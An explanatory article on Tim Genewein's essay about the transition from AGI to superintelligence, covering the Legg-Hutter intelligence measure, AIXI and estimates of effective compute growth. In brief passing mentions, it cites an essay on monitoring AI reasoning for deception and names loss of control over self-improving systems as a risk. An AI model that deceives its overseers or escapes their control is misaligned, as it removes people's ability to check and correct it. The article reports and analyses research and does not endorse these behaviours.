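# Tim Genewein's "What comes after AGI?": the November 2026 Google DeepMind essay on the transition from AGI to superintelligence

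## The essay, the report behind it and the basic terms

*What comes after AGI?*, by Tim Genewein, is an essay on how artificial intelligence might develop once it matches people at most mental work. Genewein is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The essay came out on 19 November 2026 on the website of the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind had started two months earlier. It draws on a longer technical report, *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and 13 co-authors first released in June 2026.

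Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that performs about as well as a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The report takes human-level AI as its starting point and covers what would come next, leaving aside the old dispute over whether anyone can build AGI.

### Six terms

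A model is a program that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which nobody writes by hand. The spam filter in an email account is a small model that takes a message and outputs a probability that the message is junk. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of parameters or more.

Training is the process that sets the parameters. To train a spam filter, a developer feeds it many messages that people have already sorted into junk and not junk. The filter guesses whether each message is junk, and after each guess an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have made the guess better. A chatbot's training starts the same way, except that the chatbot guesses the next piece of a text, trillions of times.

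Inference is running a model after it has been trained. For example, when someone asks a chatbot what to cook with two eggs and a leek, the model produces an answer without changing its parameters.

Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes. A phone that grows hot while it edits a holiday video gives a feel for it, since a longer video means more arithmetic, and arithmetic costs time and electricity. For language models there is a handy rule of thumb. Engineers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because working out the corrections costs roughly twice as much as making the guess. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, then:

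training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, while generating a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴. The model could therefore write about 60 billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as training. The number is lower for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because it generates many more tokens per answer. This difference matters for any argument about cheap AI labour because the large amount of compute for training is needed only once, and each further piece of work adds little to it.

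An AI agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last. If a user asks how to reach Leeds by noon, a plain chatbot will describe the trains, while an agent can look up the timetable, fill in the booking form and try again if the payment fails. Each step requires another round of inference, so an agent can use far more compute on a task than a chatbot uses on a reply.

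A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, which lets people compare models. A model trained on the benchmark's questions may score well without having the skill the benchmark should measure, just as a learner driver who has practised the examiner's exact route may pass the test and still drive badly in the next town.

### What the essay argues

Genewein holds that the question of what lies beyond AGI is moving from philosophical speculation into empirical research and governance. The essay starts by placing AGI partway along a continuum of general intelligence. It then describes "cognitive industrialization", in which AI makes cognitive work standardized, cheap and available in bulk. This change is driven by growth in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein estimates that effective compute grows at least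 tenfold a year, which alone could make much cognitive work cheap. The essay next discusses four paths from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in turn: scaling up models and data, shifts to a new technological paradigm, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The closing part, on "the many roads to ASI", considers these paths together.

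Some parts of this argument are easier to test today than others. People outside Google can check a growth rate for effective compute against their own records of chips and algorithms. A forecast of cheap cognitive work needs further assumptions about what the compute can do and who wants that work. The four paths are conjectures about systems more capable than AGI, so evidence from current systems bears on them only indirectly.

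### The report and its revision

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) provides the technical basis for the essay. Google DeepMind posted the report on its site on 12 June 2026, and a preprint followed the same day. The 14 authors include Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and is its Chief AGI Scientist, and Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctorate. Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would do as well as possible across all computable environments. Nobody can build AIXI, but it serves as the theoretical endpoint of the report's continuum. The report calls this endpoint Universal AI and places ASI between AGI and it.

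The report covers topics that don't have their own section in the essay, especially the frictions that could slow or stop progress along the four paths. Genewein and colleagues' main conclusion is that nobody can rule out further acceleration over the next few years. If it happens, they think society should expect a series of transformative changes, and that the common picture of a single large step when AGI arrives could be wrong.

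A second version followed on 1 September 2026. The June abstract listed the four paths as scaling, paradigm shifts, recursive improvement and large collectives of agents. Among other changes, the September version swapped the last two in the abstract, putting recursive improvement at the end. The essay keeps the later order.

They also changed how they handle uncertainty. In the June abstract, they give the difficulty of prediction as the reason one cannot exclude acceleration. In September, they concede that large uncertainties remain but maintain that one still cannot exclude it. They also replaced "could imply" with "would imply" when describing the series of changes that would follow from acceleration. These small edits all make the statement firmer, although the core claim is still only that acceleration is possible.

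Two early summaries give an idea of the frictions that the report discusses. An English newsletter summary under the report's own title, *from agi to asi*, counts six. So do AI寒武纪, in *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a Chinese summary from June that goes through them one by one:

- The supply of high-quality text for training may run out within this decade.
- Investment, chip production and energy may not keep pace with the demands of scaling. The report considers data centres in space as a way round this, along with the damage they might do to the ozone layer and the crowding of orbits.
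- Today's recipe, a large neural network with further training and extra reasoning time on top, may not reach even AGI.
- Research gets harder as a field matures and the easy discoveries run out, though AI that automates research could offset this.
- AI that learns from human concepts may be unable to form new ones. This is the "abstraction barrier", an idea of the co-author Alexander Lerchner.
- Governments and the public may slow AI down on purpose, through regulation or in a backlash.

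Summaries can make the report's claims sound stronger than they are. The headline of the AI寒武纪 piece says the world may be entering an age of "continuous explosions", where the abstract describes a series of societal changes. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, stays closer to the text. It quotes the report's threshold for AGI, at least median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, and includes the authors' doubts about whether a machine could find new concepts by itself.

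### The DeepMind Institute and Google's interest

The institute opened on 16 September 2026. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers from Google, DeepMind and elsewhere that aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public. Genewein's two texts, a long report for specialists and a shorter essay for everyone else, fit that aim.

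Three directors run the DeepMind Institute, and *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) gives their posts. Legg is also the managing editor. Demis Hassabis is co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. James Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. In the opening essay, which they wrote together, the three define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This sounds more demanding than the median-human standard in Genewein's report. They concede that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but expect those gaps to close soon. The dangers they name include cyberattacks, biological risks and a loss of control over future systems that improve themselves.

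In the other launch essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued for keeping AI reasoning readable so that people can watch it for deception, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven economic policies for a world with AGI, and Stephen Cave wrote on utopianism. A week later, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggested in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any single model. Genewein's third path uses a similar mechanism, collectives of agents, as a route beyond AGI.

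The DeepMind Institute calls the pieces it publishes "conversation starters" that reflect each author's own ideas and research, and says they "should not be read as Google's official view". Its directors say that contributors will not always agree. *What comes after AGI?* therefore presents one researcher's views, and Google has not committed itself to the essay's forecasts.

Google has a large stake in the subject. It builds and sells AI models, designs chips for them and rents out computing power, so an argument that more compute will by itself make mental work cheap is also an argument for the company's investments. Constantin notes that in August 2026 a DeepMind executive linked AI spending to self-improving machines, the last of Genewein's four paths. Google also has an interest in government rules for such systems, and one of the launch essays, by Hassabis, proposes a framework for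 testing the most advanced models.

Not everything the people involved have said in public supports selling more AI sooner. Legg told the *Financial Times* at the launch that it was too early to say AGI had arrived, and that capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, had just called for slower releases of frontier models, a proposal Legg found "worth considering".

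Legg co-wrote the report, directs the institute and is managing editor of the platform that published the essay. This overlap is a better reason for caution than the company's name on the site. Publication there is not independent review, and the essay's figures need support from data that Google did not produce.

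## How the essay defines AGI and superintelligence

Genewein opens the essay with "the continuum of general intelligence", a single scale for people and machines that extends past AGI and ASI to a theoretical limit. The human level is a familiar point on this scale, but nothing about it suggests that progress should stop there. The longer report contains the exact definitions and mathematics.

AGI only has to match the median human, but Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. A system that matched human experts in all areas without exceeding them would fall between AGI and ASI, a range for which the essay has no name.

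### The Legg-Hutter measure

The report defines the scale formally, using a formula from *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by Legg and Hutter, who are also two of the report's authors. They compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and took the common core to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Their formal version has an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. The agent always wants as much reward as possible, but what earns a reward depends on the environment. In one it might be winning a game, in another solving a puzzle. The agent's intelligence is then:

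Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments, which are those that a computer program could simulate. An environment can involve chance as long as a program can calculate the odds.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
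- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, for example, because a very short program can print it. The length depends on the "reference machine", which is in effect the choice of programming language.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
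- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter weight the environments for two reasons. First, there are infinitely many computable environments, and *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, points out that they cannot all have equal weight. Second, Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule.

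Complexity here differs from difficulty. An intricate world that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

### A worked example with three coin games

Legg and Hutter illustrate their set-up with a game in which a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. Suppose there are three versions of this game, each with 100 rounds and a reward of 0.01 for every correct guess. The complexities below are invented, and real programs would be much longer.

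- With trick coins, both coins always land heads. The complexity is 2 bits, so the weight is 1/4.
- With fair coins, the complexity is 3 bits and the weight is 1/8.
- In the pattern game, the number of heads runs 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The complexity is 5 bits and the weight is 1/32.

Three players try all of them. The stubborn player always guesses 1. The adaptive player guesses 1 until the same result has come up ten times in a row, and from then on guesses that result. The specialist guesses 0, 1, 2 in rotation.

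| Player | Trick coins (1/4) | Fair coins (1/8) | Pattern (1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.073 |
| Adaptive | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.298 |
| Specialist | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.155 |

The adaptive player, for instance, scores 1/4 × 0.90 + 1/8 × 0.50 + 1/32 × 0.33 ≈ 0.298. The specialist scores only about half as much, even though it plays the most complex game perfectly.

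### AIXI, the top of the scale

An ideal player would do better than the adaptive player by keeping a list of the games it might be in and crossing off each one that the results contradict. It would first guess two heads, because trick coins have the largest weight. If the first toss showed no heads, it would rule out trick coins and guess one next, a good guess in both remaining games. It would score about 0.343, compared with 0.344 for a player who knew from the start which game it was in.

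AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, does the same with every computable environment on its list. It gives each one a starting probability, lower for more complex environments, updates the probabilities after every observation and picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an experiment that is likely to increase later reward already has a high expected reward. Once AIXI is sure enough about its environment, it stops experimenting. No other agent can have a higher Legg-Hutter score, provided that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states this condition explicitly.

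AIXI is the best agent on average, but it can still do badly in particular cases. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or No?". Players get the note if they say yes and lose it if they say no, so any sensible player soon says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes, and only a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew.

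Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. To find the shortest program that produces an environment, one would have to try all the shorter ones. Some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved that there is no general way to tell which. The same problem makes the Legg-Hutter score incomputable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests replacing the weights with Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior", which favours environments that a computer can generate quickly. According to Genewein and colleagues, such versions of AIXI are computable but impractical, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing compute for each further gain. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine.

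AIXI can therefore tell us only a limited amount about real systems. It is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the whole procedure for training a language model. A finished chatbot should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised network might even outperform AIXI on a particular benchmark, and AIXI is only certain to do better as the range of tasks widens.

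Genewein and colleagues suggest that today's methods could advance a long way without hitting a theoretical barrier. They base this on AIXI, which combines a universal predictor with a planner. Training a large model to predict text from across the internet can be seen as a rough, computationally feasible approximation of the predictor, and agent software adds some planning. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they mention weaknesses of current models in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. The theory also doesn't provide a way to measure how far along the scale a present-day model is, or how much compute the next step would take.

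### The threshold for superintelligence

The essay defines ASI by comparison with human organisations. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It would also be at least ten times faster, taking a year or less. The human organisation may draw on the world's whole population and organise itself in whatever way works best, even if that means relying on one brilliant individual.

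At the low end, 10,000 experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years, or 2,500 careers of 40 years each. With 50,000 experts, the total is 500,000 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, the lower figure is 200 million hours. An ASI that took exactly one year, running continuously, would have to do the equivalent of about 23,000 hours of expert work every hour.

100,000 copies of an AGI running for a year would not necessarily be an ASI. Experts who exchange ideas for a decade can build on each other's results, and some problems can't be split into parts that workers can tackle at the same time. The copies would also start from the median human level, well below that of experts.

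The authors offer these numbers to give their definition "a bit more flavor", but they don't use them consistently. In the summary at the end of the report, they refer to thousands of experts working for years, which could mean ten times fewer experts. The definition is too loose to determine whether a particular system meets it.

Without the 2010 cutoff, the experts might first build an ASI and use it to solve the problem, so no machine would ever count as superhuman. Ten years is too short to build an ASI from 2010 technology. By 2020, AI researchers starting from that technology had got only as far as GPT-3, a language model well short of AGI.

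Superhuman chess programs don't qualify as ASI, because ASI has to be general. Legg and Hutter made this point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Genewein and colleagues rule out DeepMind's own AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for the same reason. All three systems are specialists, like the one in the coin games.

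The authors also considered a "human obsolescence" definition of ASI, which a system would meet once adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to its performance. Chess engines have arguably reached this point, since a grandmaster's advice is unlikely to improve a top engine's moves. The authors rejected the definition because it could set the bar much higher, as people with powerful AI tools might keep contributing something for a long time. They also thought it would mislead readers, because even if people had no cognitive work left to add, someone would still have to direct the ASI towards results that people find worthwhile.

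### Why AI might not stop at the human level

The report lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. They arise because an AI is a program whose full code is available, and they grow as computers improve:

- AI can take in and put out information faster. Today's language models can read several books in seconds.
- It can think faster, either by running each step more quickly or by doing more steps in parallel.
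- It can hold more in working memory and memorise more. Current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- It can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running, or spread itself over several machines.
- It can make perfect copies of itself, including everything it has learned. Operators can back up these copies, pause them and start as many as they need.
- It can share experience directly. One copy can replay what another went through, and identical copies can even pool the adjustments that learning makes to their parameters.

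People also benefit from faster computers, but less than AI systems do. Training 1,000 more surgeons takes a country many years and many teachers, whereas running 1,000 more copies of a program takes only the hardware.

However, a system that learns to act from shared records of someone else's actions may draw the wrong lessons about cause and effect. The authors also name some advantages of biology. Brains may use less energy because they compute with continuous signals instead of digits. The authors also discuss an argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine without this limit may never need such abstractions and so may not learn to form them, a worry related to the abstraction barrier.

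Genewein and colleagues conclude from the six advantages that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. This is plausible for speed, memory and numbers, but weaker for the quality of ideas, since a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher all start with the same blind spots.

### What even an ASI could not do

An ASI would still face limits, and the report sorts them into six groups.

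Physics limits how fast signals travel, how much energy computation takes and how much information fits into a given space. Light takes about 57 milliseconds to travel the 17,000 kilometres between London and Sydney. A chip running at a billion cycles per second completes 57 million cycles in that time, so an ASI spread across the globe could not work as one tightly connected mind at the speed of its chips.

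The essay's threshold requires an ASI to be ten times faster on virtually all tasks, but many experiments have to run in real time. If a medical trial must follow patients for five years, a faster mind won't shorten it unless a simulation can replace the patients. Without such a simulation, a ten-year project that includes the trial couldn't be finished in one year. The speed requirement makes sense only for tasks that consist mostly of thinking.

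Building things also takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be made with finite resources. An ASI can't know everything about the world either, because measurements have limited precision and much goes unobserved, which restricts what it can predict or control.

The remaining limits are mathematical. Complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Provably perfect chess, for example, would require searching through too many possible games even for an ASI. Other tasks are logically impossible. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It is also impossible to write a program that can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop.

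These limits are firm, but we can rarely use them to answer practical questions. Chess engines beat every human without playing perfectly, because good shortcuts exist. For many problems, the only way to learn whether a good shortcut exists may be to look for one and try it. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that we cannot tell from the theory whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate.

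### Objections to a single scale

Real systems have uneven abilities. A model may write excellent code and fail at a task that a child finds easy, and a single score doesn't show this. In the coin games, the adaptive player's score of 0.298 doesn't reveal that it does poorly at the pattern game. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems' abilities may be jagged compared with people's, and that progress may be jagged too. The smooth scale describes what ideal algorithms would gain from more compute. This answers the objection but makes the theory less useful for judging an actual model, particularly around AGI, where a system only has to handle "most" tasks and can still have many gaps.

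The human baseline also moves, because people become more capable with better tools and education. The authors therefore fix it at today's median person for AGI and at 2010 technology for ASI. But the imaginary experts of 2010 cannot use newer tools such as AlphaFold, which a biology team in 2026 can. An AI could thus outperform the 2010 group and still do worse than a present-day company with good AI tools. The longer the cutoff stays at 2010, the less useful the label "superintelligence" becomes for comparing an AI with the organisations around it.

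More basically, an average over all computable tasks may not measure anything that people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the score depends on the reference machine and that simple environments dominate it. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly the whole score. In ordinary text encoding, 100 bits is about twelve letters. The rules of chess or a description of an office job would take far more.

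In the coin games, changing the reference machine can reverse the order of the two players. If a different programming language had a short command for repeating patterns, the pattern game might take 2 bits and trick coins 5. The specialist's score would then rise to 0.302 and the adaptive player's would fall to 0.173. A shift of three bits is enough to multiply or divide a weight by eight, so the scores can change this much despite the usual defence that switching machines changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two.

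Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They also say the measure could be limited to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict limit would remove many of AIXI's guarantees, while a softer one would only give such tasks more weight. Their main reply is that they use the score to show what happens as the range of tasks widens, and don't take it literally. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) similarly describes the measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

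In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), the newsletter writer Mike Brock rejects the idea of a scale of intelligence. He recalls that the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence in 1923 as whatever intelligence tests test, and argues that nobody has since justified the assumption that it is a quantity.

The report's definition of ASI can avoid much of this criticism because it doesn't need a single number. The adaptive player does at least as well as the stubborn one in all three games, so no choice of weights could put the stubborn player ahead. Similarly, a system that outperformed large groups of experts on every task would rank above them on any reasonable scale, and the definition's "virtually all" tasks comes close to that. Between AGI and ASI, however, two systems may each be better at different things, like the adaptive player and the specialist, and which is further along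 then depends on the chosen weights.

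## The claim that effective compute grows tenfold a year

Nobody can calculate from the theory of AIXI how much compute the step from AGI to ASI would take. How fast compute grows is easier to establish, and much of the essay depends on it. Genewein estimates that effective compute has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI成本或暴降百万倍！谷歌DeepMind预测：未来10年脑力劳动将迎来工业化* (2026), the estimate has three parts. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on AI hardware, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The longer report has the same factors and multiplies them in a footnote:

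1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10. They call the result conservative and place it at the lower end of published estimates, but they warn that the uncertainties compound and that the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Suppose a laboratory buys chips for $100 million this year and $250 million next year. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation by then, the second purchase provides 3.75 times as much compute as the first. Suppose researchers have also found how to reach the same performance with a third of the computation. Matching the new chips' results with the old methods would then take 11.25 times the compute of the first purchase. This total is called "effective" compute because it counts the threefold gain from more efficient methods as well as the 3.75-fold increase in hardware capacity.

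### Hardware and investment

The hardware factor has the longest record. Compute per dollar has improved about 1.5 times a year for six decades, through Moore's law (the regular shrinking of transistors) and related advances, and Genewein and colleagues consider this factor perhaps the least uncertain of the three. Data on leading AI supercomputers suggest a slightly lower rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects statistics on AI, found that the performance of these machines doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every thirteen. Performance therefore grew about 2.5 times a year and cost about 1.9 times, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3 times a year.

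The investment factor covers only the last decade, and it depends on decisions that companies can reverse. The report's main check compares the product of the hardware and investment factors, 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, with the growth in compute used for the largest training runs, which was about fourfold a year. This is weaker support than it looks, because a developer can also enlarge a training run by running it for longer or by using more of the chips it already has.

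Growth in compute spending differs a lot between companies. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put OpenAI's growth at 3 times a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending by the big cloud companies is growing more slowly, but it matters more for the total because five of them hold about 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital spending quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and June 2026. That is growth of a little over 1.5 times a year, although some of this money isn't for AI and the AI part has probably grown faster.

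Counting chips avoids having to separate prices from budgets. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The compute used in the largest training runs for language models has grown faster than either, at about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI's key figures.

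| What grows | Growth per year | Multiplied by 3 for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5 | 15 |
| The report's hardware and investment factors | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| New capacity added per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The 2.5 in the bottom row happens to equal the report's investment factor, but it already includes the improvement in chips, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count that improvement twice.

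The tenfold figure looks low for the biggest training runs and about right for the world's total stock of compute since 2022, but it may be too high for that stock over the next few years. If the amount of compute added each year grows 2.5-fold annually, older chips will soon make up a negligible part of the total, and the total's growth will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

Additions had grown about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Some suppliers are still speeding up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs, Google's own AI chips, within a single quarter.

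### Algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute methods from different years need to reach the same level of performance. In an early example, Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews both results, along with an objection by Whitfill that models with better algorithms usually also had more compute. This makes the two effects hard to separate, and correcting for it might shrink the estimate by about a factor of ten.

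These gains work out to yearly rates below the report's factor of 3. A 44-fold gain in seven years is 1.7 times a year. A 22,000-fold gain in eleven years is 2.5 times a year, or 2.0 after Whitfill's correction. Genewein and colleagues describe the improvement in image recognition as about twice the rate of Moore's law, "that is 3x per year". But growth compounds, so twice the Moore's law rate of 1.5 times a year is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times a year.

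A newer study by Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher algorithmic gain, about 6 times a year for modern models. It put many benchmarks on a common scale so that it could compare models that had never taken the same tests. A factor of 3 is a reasonable choice between 2 and 6, but it is conservative only compared with the 2025 estimate. Multiplied by the report's other two factors, an algorithmic gain of 2 gives 7.5 times a year overall, and a gain of 6 gives 22.5.

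### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older version. Then they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

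The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gives a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers displaced, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold one. After adding other innovations from the literature, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

Most of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of networks of different sizes, which showed that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 compute levels, the fitted curves imply that it would need about 77 times as much.

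Another gain of this kind came from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. The older rule performs about as well as the newer one at small scale but wastes compute at large scale.

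At 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the newer rule a factor of 3.7, which multiply to about 1,300. Measured in powers of ten, that is 3.1 out of 3.5, or 88% of the gain. This conflicts with the report, which attributes algorithmic progress largely to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. The exact split is uncertain, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 figures are a long extrapolation, but the small gains from individual components were measured directly.

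The problem with the tenfold claim is that its three factors may not be independent. For example, suppose an algorithm's advantage doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, the algorithm's measured efficiency would rise by a factor of about 1.5 a year without any new discovery. Its efficiency would stop rising if compute stopped growing.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argued on 26 November that the resulting bias is probably small. Davidson's concern is whether AI could speed up its own development through better software alone, on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and he accepts that scale-dependent gains make this less likely. How much less depends on how companies measure progress. His guess, illustrated with made-up numbers, runs as follows:

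- A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and new algorithms.
- From the curve that relates compute to performance for the 2025 algorithms, it works out that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.
- To remove the effect of scale, the company should instead train the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, the gain at constant scale is 2.5.

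The two answers are close because compute only tripled between the models. When researchers compare algorithms across a thousandfold increase in compute, the distortion can be much larger. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

This seems right for a company that compares each model with the previous year's. It is less reassuring for the historical studies behind the report's factor of 3, which compare models many years apart. Even the small bias in Davidson's example compounds, since using 3.3 a year instead of 2.5 overstates the gain over ten years about 18-fold. But gains that depend on scale are real for anyone who does scale up, so they belong in the calculation as long as compute keeps growing.

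### What compounding does to the figure

At tenfold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten billionfold in ten. The report gives the first figure for the end of this decade and the second on the assumption that the trends of the last decade continue for another. The table shows how both figures change with the assumptions. "Investment stops growing" means that companies keep spending the same amount every year.

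| Assumption | Growth per year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth continues | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year | 22.5 | 11,000 | 5.8 million | 33 trillion |
| Algorithms improve 2 times a year | 7.5 | 420 | 24,000 | 560 million |
| Investment stops growing now | 4.5 | 91 | 1,800 | 3.4 million |
| Investment stops growing after 3 years | 10, then 4.5 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 37 million |
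| All growth ends after 5 years | 10, then 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The figures in the rows without investment growth are probably too high, because they keep the algorithmic factor at 3 and some of that gain would disappear if training runs stopped getting larger. But AI that automates AI research could raise the factor.

Small errors in the yearly growth rate compound into large errors over ten years. Rounding 11.25 down to 10 removes more than two thirds of the ten-year total. If each of the three factors were 20% too high, the yearly product would be 1.7 times too high and the ten-year total about 240 times too high.

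The same errors look smaller when measured in time. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes 4.6 years instead of three, arriving in 2031 instead of late 2029. A ten-billionfold increase takes about 15 years instead of ten. A forecast can be wrong by a factor of thousands about the compute available in a given year and still be only a few years off about when a given amount will be reached.

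### How many agents could run

The essay expresses growth as an increase in the number of agents. According to 凤凰网, the effective number of agents at today's level could rise more than a thousandfold by 2030 and more than a billionfold within ten years if the trends continue. The thousandfold figure matches the report's for effective compute. The billionfold figure is a tenth of the report's and corresponds to growth of 7.9 times a year, but the two are compatible because the essay gives a billionfold as a minimum.

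But one can't infer the number of agents directly from effective compute, because the factor of 3 for algorithms applies to training, and running agents is inference. A method can improve one without the other. Suppose that better-chosen text lets a model with 100 billion parameters learn as much from 5 trillion tokens as it once did from 10 trillion. Training then takes half the compute, but each token the model generates still takes about 200 billion operations, so the same chips can run no more agents than before. Or suppose that a developer trains a model half the size on 40 trillion tokens to match the larger model's performance. Training now takes twice as much compute as the original 10-trillion-token run, but the chips can run twice as many agents.

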